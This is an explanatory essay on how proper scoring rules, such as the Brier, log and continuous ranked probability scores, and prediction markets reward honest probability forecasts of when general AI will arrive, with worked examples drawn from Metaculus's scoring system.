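# Scoring rules and prediction markets for honest forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

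## Asking people for a probability about when AI will arrive

Forecasts of when machines will match human intelligence are hard to judge when they are made, because the outcome is years away and the forecaster may have a product to sell or a reputation for caution to protect. One remedy is to reward forecasters according to what later happens. A scoring rule computes a score from the forecast and the outcome, giving more points to forecasters who assigned more probability to what happened. A prediction market lets people buy and sell contracts that pay according to the outcome, and the price serves as a forecast.

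Metaculus is a forecasting website that scores its users' forecasts. Manifold runs prediction markets in a play money called mana, and other exchanges use real money.

### What a forecast of a date claims

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks forecasters when someone will announce a single software system able to pass a list of tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who try to tell it from a human. The question opened on 23 August 2020 and will stay open until 24 December 2199 unless it is settled sooner. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a combined forecast from about 1,900 people with a median of 8 November 2030, a lower quartile of 26 March 2028 and an upper quartile of October 2036.

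Those dates are points on a probability distribution. The crowd gives general AI one chance in four of arriving before 26 March 2028, an even chance of arriving before 8 November 2030, and three chances in four of arriving by October 2036. The last quarter of the probability covers later dates and the possibility that general AI never comes. Saying "forecasters expect general AI in 2030" would overstate the crowd's confidence, because on a rough reading November 2030 itself gets under 1%, and half of the probability falls outside the eight and a half years between the first and last dates. The distribution also may not match any one person's opinion, because the combined figure, which Metaculus calls the Community Prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

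Here, "one chance in four" is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something given what that person knows. Anyone can check a die's one-in-six chance of showing a six by rolling it many times, but general AI will arrive for the first time once, or not at all, so repeated trials can't check the 25%. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different subjective probabilities without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

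A bet shows what such a probability means in practice. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if general AI arrives before 26 March 2028 and nothing otherwise. Someone who puts the chance at 25%, and who cares only about the average return, should pay up to $25 for the ticket and sell it for anything more. The $25 is the ticket's expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability (0.25 × $100 + 0.75 × $0). Much of the theory of honest forecasting consists of calculations like this one, with points or prize money in place of the $100.

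Subjective probabilities can change quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written on 10 November, forecasts when AI will reach a stage called the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029. After METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, everyone in the group came to think that the stage would likely arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast was still honest, because it reported what he believed on the evidence he had. The new forecasts concern a different event from the Metaculus question and assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the two dates are not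 directly comparable. The Metaculus figures, from 26 October, also predate METR's estimate.

### Yes/no questions, date questions, medians and means

Forecasters answer a yes/no question, such as whether general AI will arrive by 2030, with a single probability, and a date question with a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus added the second kind of question at the end of 2016, and its *Me-calculus* (2016) described the forecaster's task as spreading a fixed amount of probability over the possible values. Because the total is fixed, putting more probability on 2028 means putting less on other years. A forecaster who feels sure of the date can concentrate the probability in a narrow peak, which earns more points if the peak is in the right place, while one who feels unsure can spread it more widely.

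A date forecast also gives the probability that AI will arrive by any given date, which is the total probability the forecast puts before that date. Metaculus can plot this running total as a curve. The yes/no version of the question can be ambiguous, because "by 2030" can mean either before 1 January 2030 or before the end of 2030. With linear interpolation between the published quartiles, the crowd's probability that general AI will arrive is about 42% on the first reading and about 51% on the second.

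The two forms also differ in when a forecaster can expect an answer. A yes/no question about 2030 has a deadline, and if general AI hasn't arrived by then, the answer is No and forecasters get their scores. The date question has no such deadline until 2199. A sceptic who thinks general AI is a century away could be scored on the yes/no question in a few years, but would have to wait the whole century for a full score on the date question.

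The Metaculus distribution is lopsided, with its lower quartile about two years and seven months before the median and its upper quartile nearly six years after. In a distribution with a long late tail like this, the mean normally falls later than the median. The median is the date that splits the probability in half, while the mean, or expected value, is the average of all the dates weighted by their probability. Remote possibilities can therefore move the mean a lot without moving the median. In August 2025, for instance, the question's page showed 1.4% of the probability beyond 2199. Moving that 1.4% from the year 2200 to the year 3000 would not change the median, but it would make the mean about eleven years later (1.4% of 800). If any of that 1.4% stands for "never", the distribution has no finite mean. In *Metaculus and medians*, an essay by a defender of trading, the mean of a Metaculus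 distribution likewise depends on whether the calculation stops at the 95th percentile or continues to the 99th.

Comparing forecasts across websites can mislead when one reports a mean and another a median. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and resolves by the same criteria, but it displays a mean. In April 2026 that mean was 2036.38, or roughly May 2036, more than five years later than a Metaculus median of 2030. Some of the gap may reflect real disagreement, but it is weak evidence that the two crowds hold different beliefs, because the numbers are different statistics from different months and the Manifold market is small.

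### What it means for a question to resolve

Under ordinary scoring, none of these forecasts earns anything until the question resolves, meaning that someone with the authority to do so declares the answer. A trader can sell earlier, at a profit or a loss, but a contract held to the end pays only after the question resolves. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. They follow its resolution criteria, the written conditions for how and when to settle it, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. A yes/no question can resolve to a plain answer. For example, "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?" resolved No. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) A date question usually resolves to a date, but it can also resolve as outside its range. This happened when the SpaceX Super Heavy booster had not flown by 29 March 2022, the last date the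 question allowed.

Some questions end without an answer. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when they cannot establish what happened, for example because reports conflict. They annul it when the facts are clear but the question did not cover them, or when one of its assumptions was false. In either case nobody gets a score, so someone who has carefully maintained a forecast for six years gets no more credit than a careless forecaster.

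The question resolves to the date on which the criteria were met, though administrators may establish that date only later. This helps explain why the October figures for Metaculus's easier question, on "weakly general" AI, showed a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, a month in the past. Stale forecasts may be part of the reason, since a forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it. But a forecaster can also sensibly believe that some existing system already meets the criteria and that nobody has yet shown it.

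### Honesty, effort and accuracy

A forecast is honest if it reports what the forecaster believes. Someone who expects general AI in 2040 but tells investors 2029 is being dishonest, and so is a professor who expects it in 2029 but says 2050 to avoid sounding excitable. Proper scoring rules discourage this by giving forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs. The advice to users on Metaculus is therefore to predict what they think the probability is and not try to game the scoring.

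A forecaster can report an honest probability without doing any research. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* acknowledges that a user can earn decent scores by copying the Community Prediction, because it is better than most individual forecasts. A user who trusts the crowd more than their own judgement is still reporting what they believe, so a rule that rewards sincere reports does not penalise them for copying. Many Metaculus tournaments therefore hide the crowd's forecast for a period after a question opens. Users can also copy forecasts made by AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, though it remains unclear how well this carries over to less ordinary questions.

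Scores do encourage some effort. On Metaculus's Baseline score, which measures a forecast against pure chance, answering 50% to a yes/no question earns zero whatever happens. A forecaster whose research leads to a well-founded 80% can expect about 28 points. Whether that gain justifies a week of reading depends on how much the forecaster values the points, not just on whether the scoring rule is proper.

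A sincere forecast can still be inaccurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, even though they have the most obvious commercial reason to promise early dates. Eighteen months is a short test, and because progress was rapid, it favoured anyone inclined to predict fast progress. It still shows that neither sincerity nor a good record in other fields guarantees an accurate forecast of AI, and that people with a motive to exaggerate can forecast fairly well.

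Incentives for honesty ensure only that people report what they really believe. This is still useful, because readers can't start to assess how good the beliefs of 1,900 people are until they know that those people reported them honestly.

### Three proposals and a doubt about all of them

Metaculus and others who favour scoring want to ask each person directly for a probability and keep a record of how well each one does. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard* announced the site's present scoring system, which is meant to be simple and consistent, pick out real skill, and give people a reason to report their true beliefs. On this view, a forecast is a statement by an identifiable forecaster, and a long record of forecasts shows whom to listen to.

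Defenders of trading think a posted price works better. People buy if they think the price is too low and sell if they think it is too high, and each gains or loses in proportion to how right they were and how much they staked. *Metaculus and medians* argues that forecasters underrate this arrangement, which already governs trillions of dollars of transactions a day. Trading gives more weight to people with strong views, provided they are willing to bet on them. Markets can also yield a distribution. *Forecasting AGI* derives one from Manifold's prices for AGI and finds its shape plausible, with the cumulative probability rising fast at first and more slowly after 2029. Metaculus staff list what they see as their platform's advantages over markets, but also say they would like to see markets used more.

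The third proposal addresses the long wait for scores. Ordinary scoring rules can't score a forecast until the event resolves, and *Proper proxy scoring rules*, a 2017 paper, argues that many uses of forecasts need scores sooner. For example, someone who combines many people's forecasts gets a better result by giving the more accurate people more weight, and so needs to know early who they are. The paper proposes scoring each forecast immediately against a proxy, a stand-in for the outcome that is available now. This is appealing for a question that may stay open until 2199, but the scores would then be useful only if the proxy is good.

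Sceptics doubt that these methods work for the arrival of advanced AI, because the event is distant and disputed, and could change the reward's value. The objection about distance is somewhat weaker now that a quarter of the crowd's probability falls within seventeen months of the October figures, but it still applies to anyone who expects a late date.

The dispute over what would count as AGI is harder to dismiss. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether the system that settles the Metaculus question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. The price stood at 76%. The market has so little money in it that this number is weak evidence, but the suspicion is common, and supporters of forecasting share a version of it. Astral Codex Ten complains that prediction markets and Metaculus repeatedly disappoint readers by "gaming resolution criteria".

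A prize for forecasting when AGI will arrive may be worth much more or much less to its winner than it seemed when they made the forecast, because AGI could change the economy. On Metaculus, 35 forecasters gave a median estimate of 7.41% a year for world economic growth five years after AGI, more than double the recent pace. On another Metaculus question, 168 forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. If that happened, forecasters who had given it a higher probability could not collect a reward for being right.

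## Why a proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast

Suppose the people who run a website ask forecasters how likely it is that a system meeting the criteria of Metaculus's general AI question will exist by the end of 2027. Nadia, an invented forecaster, thinks the chance is 20%. She can enter any number, and nobody can check it against what she believes. The people who run the website need a payment formula under which she does best by entering 20%, and they have to choose it without knowing her number.

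### Why the obvious formula fails

The obvious formula pays Nadia, in dollars, the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she reports 20%, she gets $0.20 if the system exists and $0.80 if it doesn't. This looks fair, because a forecaster who gave the outcome more probability earns more. But her expected payment from a report of r is

0.2 × r + 0.8 × (1 − r) = 0.8 − 0.6r

which falls as r rises. The honest report earns her 68 cents on average, and a report of 0% earns her 80 cents. If she believed 80% instead, she would do best to report 100%. For a belief p, each extra unit of r changes the expected payment by 2p − 1, so everyone below 50% gains by claiming that the system is impossible and everyone above 50% gains by claiming that it is certain. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives students the same result as an exercise. A website that paid this way could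 not tell a forecaster who gives general AI a 5% chance from one who gives it 45%, because both would report zero.

Weather forecasters faced this kind of problem early. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that scoring schemes led forecasters to "hedging" and "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a scheme that could not influence forecasters in any undesirable way, and he thought this was possible if they stated probabilities.

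### The Brier score

Brier's solution was to penalise the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Nadia's loss is (1 − r)² if the system exists and r² if it doesn't. With a belief of p, her expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so she minimises her expected loss by reporting exactly what she believes. The second term, p(1 − p), is the expected loss that remains because the future is uncertain. If p = 0.2, an honest report gives an expected loss of 0.16. Reporting 0%, the best choice under the obvious formula, raises it to 0.20.

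Brier illustrated the score with ten rain forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranges from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures above. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 0% every time because dry weather was more common would have scored 0.60. A forecaster who can't tell which occasions are more likely to bring rain therefore does best to state the long-run frequency each time, rather than forecast only 0% or 100%.

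### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecast of 100% that comes true and negative for anything less, so higher is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace both the log score and the general idea of a rule that rewards honest forecasts back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

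Nadia's expected log score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). If she reports r instead of p, she gives up on average

D = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To see that misreporting can never help, use the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Reversing the sign of D turns the ratios upside down, which gives

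−D = p ln(r/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ (r − p) + ((1 − r) − (1 − p)) = 0.

So D is never negative, and it is zero only when r = p.

The table shows what Nadia can expect from five possible reports, given her belief of 20%.

| Report | Payment equal to the probability | Brier loss (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.2000 | minus infinity |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.1700 | −0.545 |
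| 20% | 0.68 | 0.1600 | −0.500 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.1625 | −0.507 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.2500 | −0.693 |

The same report is best under both proper rules, but they penalise extreme reports differently. A forecaster who reports 0% for an event that then happens loses one point under the Brier score and an infinite amount under the log score. The log score also penalises Nadia more for reporting 10% than for reporting 30%, which would lower her expected score by only 0.026. The Brier score penalises these two reports equally.

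A proper scoring rule gives Nadia a reason to be honest even if the website knows nothing about her beliefs and nobody is willing to bet against her. The website can also add up her scores over hundreds of questions without losing this incentive because, as Gneiting and Raftery note, a sum of proper scores is itself proper. Over enough questions, the totals also show who is accurate, since an honest forecaster with the right probabilities will end up with a better average than an honest forecaster with the wrong ones.

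### How little a small misreport costs

Suppose Nadia believes the probability is 20% but reports 25%, because it is a rounder number or because 20% might look complacent. Her expected log score falls by about 0.007 natural-log units, from −0.500 to −0.507. If the website paid $100 per unit, she would expect to lose 70 cents. On Metaculus's Baseline score, which rescales the log score, she would expect to lose about one point out of 28.

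A slightly dishonest forecast loses little because the expected score is flat at its peak. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected loss is exactly (r − p)² under the Brier score and, when r is close to p, roughly (r − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) under the log score. Halving a small error therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter. Honesty still gives the best expected score, but a forecaster who would enjoy seeming a little more alarmed, or a little calmer, can do so while losing very little.

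Luck also makes the loss from misreporting hard to notice. If the system exists by the end of 2027, a report of 25% scores 0.223 better than the honest 20%, and if it doesn't, 0.065 worse. Nadia would need to answer about 1,100 independent questions of this kind before her average shortfall was twice its standard error, a common threshold for distinguishing an effect from chance. Few people will answer that many questions about AI, so a forecaster who misreports her beliefs by five points is unlikely to learn from her scores that it was a mistake.

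### Proper rules as curves and tangent lines

The Brier and log scores belong to a large family of proper scoring rules, and a graph shows what these rules have in common. The horizontal axis is the forecaster's belief, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is her expected score, with the Brier loss made negative so that higher is better. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line, because her belief only changes the weights on two fixed scores, one for each outcome. The line for a report of 20% runs from −0.04 at a belief of 0 to −0.64 at a belief of 1, and the line for a report of 25% runs from −0.0625 to −0.5625.

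At each belief, the forecaster wants the report whose line is highest. Under a proper rule, that report always matches the belief, so a forecaster who believes 20% does best by reporting 20%. The highest points at each belief form a convex curve, which bends upwards like a bowl, and each line touches the curve from below at the belief that matches its report. At Nadia's belief of 20%, the line for a report of 25% lies 0.0025 below the curve, so under the Brier score she expects to score 0.0025 less by reporting 25% than by reporting 20%.

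The construction also works in reverse. Draw any convex curve G and, for each report r, draw the tangent at r. Pay the forecaster the height of the tangent at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it doesn't:

payment if yes = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

payment if no = G(r) − rG′(r)

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so no misreport can beat the truth. The curve G(r) = r² − r gives back the Brier score, and G(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) gives the log score. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper rule for yes/no questions arises in this way. John McCarthy stated the result for any finite number of outcomes in 1956, and Leonard Savage used proper rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), a review. Gneiting and Raftery proved a version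 for outcomes of any kind, including dates, in the paper that Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, published in its final form.

The graph shows the difference between proper and strictly proper rules. A rule that pays $1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens has a V-shaped curve, made of two straight pieces that meet at 50%. Nadia has no reason to lie under this rule, but she has no reason to be precise either, because every report below 50% earns her the same 80 cents on average. A rule is strictly proper only if its curve has no straight stretches.

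The curve also determines how much a forecaster gains from research. Suppose that a week of reading would move Nadia's belief to either 5% or 35%, with equal probability. Her expected log score is −0.500 if she skips the reading and −0.423 if she does it. The gain of 0.077 is eleven times what she would lose by reporting 25% instead of 20%. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies an expert who can pay to refine an estimate, and points out that proper rules differ in how well they reward this. If the website's main aim is to encourage effort, a simple rule may be best. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Hartline, Li and colleagues, 2020) finds that when there is only one quantity to learn about, the optimal rule lets the forecaster make a simple yes-or-no bet. That is close to the V-shaped rule, which captures less detail about beliefs but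 gives a stronger incentive to investigate.

### Scoring a date

A forecast of when general AI will arrive is a curve of probability density, measured in probability per year. Paying forecasters according to the density they gave to the actual date again rewards them for overstating their confidence. Suppose a forecaster's belief is a bell curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of five years. If she reports it honestly, she can expect an average density of about 5.6% per year at the actual date. If she instead claims to be certain that AI will arrive within four years of 2035, and spreads her probability evenly over that period, the average rises to 7.2%, even though she thinks there is a 42% chance that the claim is false.

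If the score is the logarithm of the density, an honest forecast again has the best expected score. This log score is also local: it depends only on the density at the date when AI arrived, not on where the forecaster put the rest of the probability. The continuous ranked probability score, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, takes the whole forecast into account. It adds up, or strictly integrates, the Brier losses on the forecast's probabilities that AI will arrive by each possible deadline. An honest forecast minimises the expected Brier loss at each deadline, so it also minimises the expected total. The score is in years, and for someone who names a single date with certainty, it is the number of years by which that date was wrong.

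Unlike the log score, the continuous ranked probability score penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. Suppose two forecasters, Nadia and Omar, each give 20% to 2027 and 10% to 2030. Nadia puts her remaining 70% on 2031, and Omar puts his on 2050. If general AI arrives in the middle of 2030, both get a log score of ln 0.1, or −2.30, because both gave that year 10%. If each year's probability is placed at the middle of the year, Nadia's continuous ranked probability score is a loss of 0.61 years and Omar's is a loss of 9.92 years. Omar's loss is larger because most of his probability was twenty years late, while most of Nadia's was one year late.

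Statisticians disagree about whether a scoring rule should reward near misses. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should matter, and he showed that the log score is essentially the only proper rule with this property. Gneiting and Raftery call his view debatable and point out that atmospheric scientists have argued for rewarding forecasts that come close. The case for rewarding near misses is fairly strong for AI, because if advanced AI arrived in 2030, a government that had prepared for 2031 would be in a much better position than one that had prepared for 2050. Metaculus nevertheless uses only types of log score, according to a guide to scoring rules on the discussion site LessWrong.

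One practical reason to prefer the log score for this question is that general AI may never arrive. If Nadia gives "never" a 1% chance and AI arrives in 2030, her implied probability of arrival never exceeds 99% for any later deadline, so under the continuous ranked probability score her small squared errors add up without limit. A website using that score would have to stop counting at some final date, whereas with the log score it can treat everything after that date as one extra outcome with its own probability. But log scores on densities can be gamed. If a website recorded only the year of arrival and coded it as 1 January, forecasters could raise their scores at will by placing tall, narrow spikes on each 1 January. Gneiting and Raftery report that a problem of this kind emerged in a forecasting competition in 2005.

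### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that Nadia wants the highest expected score and cares about nothing else that depends on her report or the outcome. If she owns shares in an AI company or has a public reputation as a sceptic, she may have reason to report something other than what she believes. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) cites a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can recover the belief of a forecaster with a stake in the event unless the person asking knows the forecaster's preferences completely.

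She also has to expect someone to verify the outcome, whichever way it goes. If administrators annul one question in ten regardless of the answer, the incentive shrinks by a tenth and 20% is still her best report. Her best report changes when one answer is harder to verify than the other. Suppose Nadia thinks that, if a qualifying system exists by the end of 2027, there is a 50% chance that nobody will run the required tests and the question will be annulled, whereas a No would always count. She then gives a scored Yes a probability of 10% and a scored No 80%, so her best report under either the Brier or the log score is 10/(10 + 80), or about 11%. This is her honest probability of a Yes given that the question resolves, rather than her probability that a qualifying system will exist.

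The website also has to fix the rule in advance, because rescaling scores afterwards can reward dishonest forecasts. Forecasters in meteorology often use skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. According to Gneiting and Raftery, skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. If the reference forecast for Nadia's question is 10%, its Brier loss is 0.81 when the system exists and 0.01 when it doesn't. Dividing by those losses makes mistakes count 81 times as much when the system doesn't exist as when it does, and her best report drops from her honest 20% to 0.3%. The distortion fades when the improvement is divided by the reference forecast's average loss over many independent questions. Subtracting a benchmark doesn't distort the incentive as long as the forecaster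 can't affect the benchmark, which is why Metaculus's Peer score can subtract other users' average log score.

The remaining assumption is that each extra dollar or point is worth as much to Nadia as the last. Many people don't value money this way.

### Risk aversion and payment in lottery tickets

Suppose the website pays Nadia $100 minus $100 times her Brier loss. An honest report of 20% earns her $36 if the system exists and $96 if it doesn't, for an average of $84. A report of 30% earns $51 or $91, for an average of $83. Reporting 30% lowers her average payment by $1 but raises her payment in the worse case by $15. A risk-averse person, who would accept a lower average for a smaller spread, may well prefer to report 30%. If Nadia's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, her best report is about 26%.

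The website would then treat 26% as her belief. It can't easily correct for the bias, because a report of 26% could also come from someone who believes 26% and doesn't mind risk.

Hossain and Okui's remedy, the binarized scoring rule, rewards forecasters with a chance of winning a fixed prize. After the question resolves, the website draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and Nadia wins if her Brier loss is below that number. Her honest report gives her a 36% chance of winning if the system exists and a 96% chance if it doesn't, or 84% overall. A report of 30% lowers her overall chance to 83%. Since the only possible results are the prize or nothing, she can't trade a smaller prize for a safer one. Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing therefore wants the highest overall chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk.

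Economists already knew the idea of paying people in lottery tickets from Roth and Malouf's work in 1979, but the evidence for it was mixed. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found in 1999 that such tickets did worse than money at making people behave as if they were risk-neutral. In Hossain and Okui's own experiment, reports came closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the ordinary Brier payment. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same when they gave the two rules to different groups of people. These comparisons show that the binarized rule improves on the Brier payment, but they leave open whether people who understand its incentives report honestly.

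### Do people who know the incentives report more honestly?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this at the University of Pittsburgh with undergraduates who could win $8 under the binarized rule. In each of ten rounds, the computer chose a red or a blue urn at random, and the experimenters told participants the odds, such as a two-in-ten chance of red. Participants then had to report the chance that the urn was red. Since they had just been given the answer, the experimenters could count any other number as a false report. (Participants also made two further guesses in each round after seeing balls drawn from the urn.)

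About 60 people took part in each version of the experiment. Everyone was told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else participants learned about the payments.

| What participants learned | False reports, all odds | False reports when the odds were not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chance of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
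| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A short description of the rule, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing further | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Knowing the exact incentives made people less honest. Of those with full information, 15% reported the stated odds in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who had only the assurance. Most of the extra false reports were between the stated odds and 50%. In another version, participants began with only the assurance but saw their chances of winning after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

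Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain this, since participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Some people apparently failed to combine the two chances of winning into one, and the calculator helped with that. Others seem to have wanted a decent chance of winning whichever urn came up. Several wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize either way. Moving a report slightly toward 50% cost little, because the chance of winning is nearly flat around the honest report. Someone who was told that red had a 20% chance but reported 30% gave up one percentage point in the chance of winning $8, which is worth 8 cents.

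To check whether the payments themselves were the cause, Danz and colleagues showed 162 other participants only the pairs of lottery tickets, without asking what they believed. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% chose a pair closer to the middle than the one with the best overall chance of winning, and 19.8% chose a more extreme pair. The ordinary Brier payment failed a similar test, in which 39.2% of reports were false among people who knew the incentives and 25.6% among those who didn't. A later review of such experiments, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

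The pull towards the middle also appeared when people had to form their own beliefs, as forecasters of AI must, instead of repeating odds from a screen. In a second experiment, participants estimated their chance of coming first in an arithmetic contest. Among those who had only the assurance, men put their chance about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. The gap was 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, among those who saw the exact incentives. If forecasters of AI behave similarly, detailed knowledge of the payments could make sceptics and people who expect early arrival seem to disagree less than they do. In the urn experiment, the estimated pull would turn a belief of 20% into an average report of about 29%.

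It is uncertain how far this carries over to Metaculus. Its regular users choose to take part and have more practice than students in a one-hour session, but few people who forecast AI dates will have enough resolved questions to learn from their mistakes. In the experiments, the groups that did best were told that honest reporting was in their interest and were shown no figures, which supports Metaculus's plain advice to predict what you think the probability is.

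Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precision. If a government would act on any chance of general AI above 10%, it could ask forecasters only whether the chance is above or below 10%, and set payments that make the wrong answer noticeably costly. Misstating her view would then cost Nadia a meaningful part of her reward, but the government would learn only that her number was above 10%.

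## How Metaculus scores its questions on general AI

Suppose Nadia enters a distribution of dates on Metaculus's general AI question on 8 November 2026, giving 10% to the calendar year 2030. A qualifying system then appears on 8 November 2030, the median date in the crowd's October forecast. Metaculus gives her forecast two scores, one measured against chance and one against other forecasters, and averages each over the 179 years the question is due to stay open. This averaging keeps forecasters honest if they return to the question often, but it also means they can gain very few points.

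### From probability to density

Metaculus scores Nadia on the probability density she gave to the day the system appeared. It scales density so that a forecast spread evenly over the question's range of about 179 years has a density of 1. If the date axis is evenly spaced, each year takes up 1/179 of the range, so Nadia's 10% for 2030 becomes a density of 0.10 × 179, or 17.9.

Metaculus adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast and caps the density at about 35. On an evenly spaced axis, forecasters therefore have to give each year a probability between about 0.006% and 20%. Without the lower limit, the log score would give an infinite penalty to anyone who had ruled out the date that turned out to be correct.

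The range ends in 2199. Nadia can assign probability beyond it, but only as a single probability covering every later date and "never". If nobody has built a qualifying system by the end of the range, Metaculus scores that probability like a forecast on a yes/no question about whether the date falls past the upper limit.

### The Baseline score

For a date inside the range, the Baseline score is

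Baseline score = 100 × (ln(density) − ln(baseline)) / 2

where the baseline is the density of a chance forecast. That density is 1 if the question allows no dates outside its range. It is 0.95 if one end of the range is open, because the chance forecast then keeps 5% for dates beyond that end, and 0.9 if both ends are open. The general AI question lists an open end only after 2199, so its baseline is 0.95. Nadia's density of 17.9 gives her 100 × (ln 17.9 − ln 0.95)/2, or +147. Metaculus picked the divisor of 2 by looking at past results, so that scores on date and number questions would average about the same as scores on yes/no questions.

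The formula gives about +180 on this question at the maximum density of 35, and about −228 at the minimum of 0.01. Metaculus lists +183 as the best possible score on continuous questions, which ask about dates or quantities. That figure fits a question with two open ends, such as Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which accepts forecasts for dates before March 2020 and after 2200.

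On an evenly spaced axis, the chance forecast gives general AI about a 0.5% probability of arriving in each year until 2199, and anyone who has read the news can improve on that. Metaculus accepts that this baseline is easy to beat, and wanted one score that users could reliably raise with time, effort and skill.

The assumption that the axis is evenly spaced may well be wrong. On the weakly general AI question, the dates Metaculus prints along the axis bunch together near 2020, and half of them fall before 2025. If the general AI question has a similar axis, the near future takes up more of the range, so the chance forecast gives it more probability. Nadia's 10% would then earn her roughly +100 instead of +147. The highest and lowest possible scores would stay the same.

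The FAQ doesn't specify which divisor Metaculus uses to score the probability a forecaster puts on dates after 2199. The formula divides by 2 for earlier dates, but on ordinary yes/no questions Metaculus divides by ln 2, about 0.69, so a mistake lowers the score nearly three times as much. An honest forecast remains the best one only if the same divisor applies before and after 2199. If Metaculus used the yes/no divisor for the later dates, someone who believed their probability was 1.4% would do best by entering 3.9%. For most forecasters, though, the difference would barely alter the dates they enter for this century.

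### The Peer score

The Peer score replaces chance with the other people who forecast on the question:

Peer score = 100 × (ln(your density) − average of ln(each other forecaster's density)) / 2

The FAQ prints this formula without the division by 2, but the division is needed to get the FAQ's limits of +408 and −408 for continuous questions, since the logarithms of 35 and 0.01 differ by 8.16. Suppose only Nadia, Omar and a third invented forecaster, Priya, have answered the question, and the system appears in November 2030.

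| Forecaster | Probability for 2030 | Density | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10% | 17.9 | +147 | +58 |
| Omar | 5% | 9.0 | +112 | +6 |
| Priya | 2% | 3.6 | +66 | −63 |

Peer scores always add up to zero, apart from rounding, because every point by which Nadia beats Omar is a point by which Omar trails Nadia. Priya did much better than chance but has a negative Peer score because the other two did better. Peer scores are therefore a better measure of skill than Baseline scores on a question where everybody can beat chance. They also don't depend on how Metaculus spaces the dates, since a different spacing would multiply all three densities by the same number and leave the differences between their logarithms unchanged.

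Both scores keep the log score's incentive for honesty, because Nadia can't affect either benchmark. Like the log score, they give no credit for a near miss. Metaculus considered switching to a score that does, but when it asked its users, opinion was fairly evenly split. Many found it counterintuitive that forecasts close to the outcome earn nothing extra, but many also found the alternative confusing for forecasts with two peaks. Metaculus kept the simpler rule.

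### Averaging over time

Nadia's +147 is her score for one instant. Metaculus computes a score for every instant between the question's opening and its scheduled close, and her final score is the average. Any time before her first forecast counts as zero.

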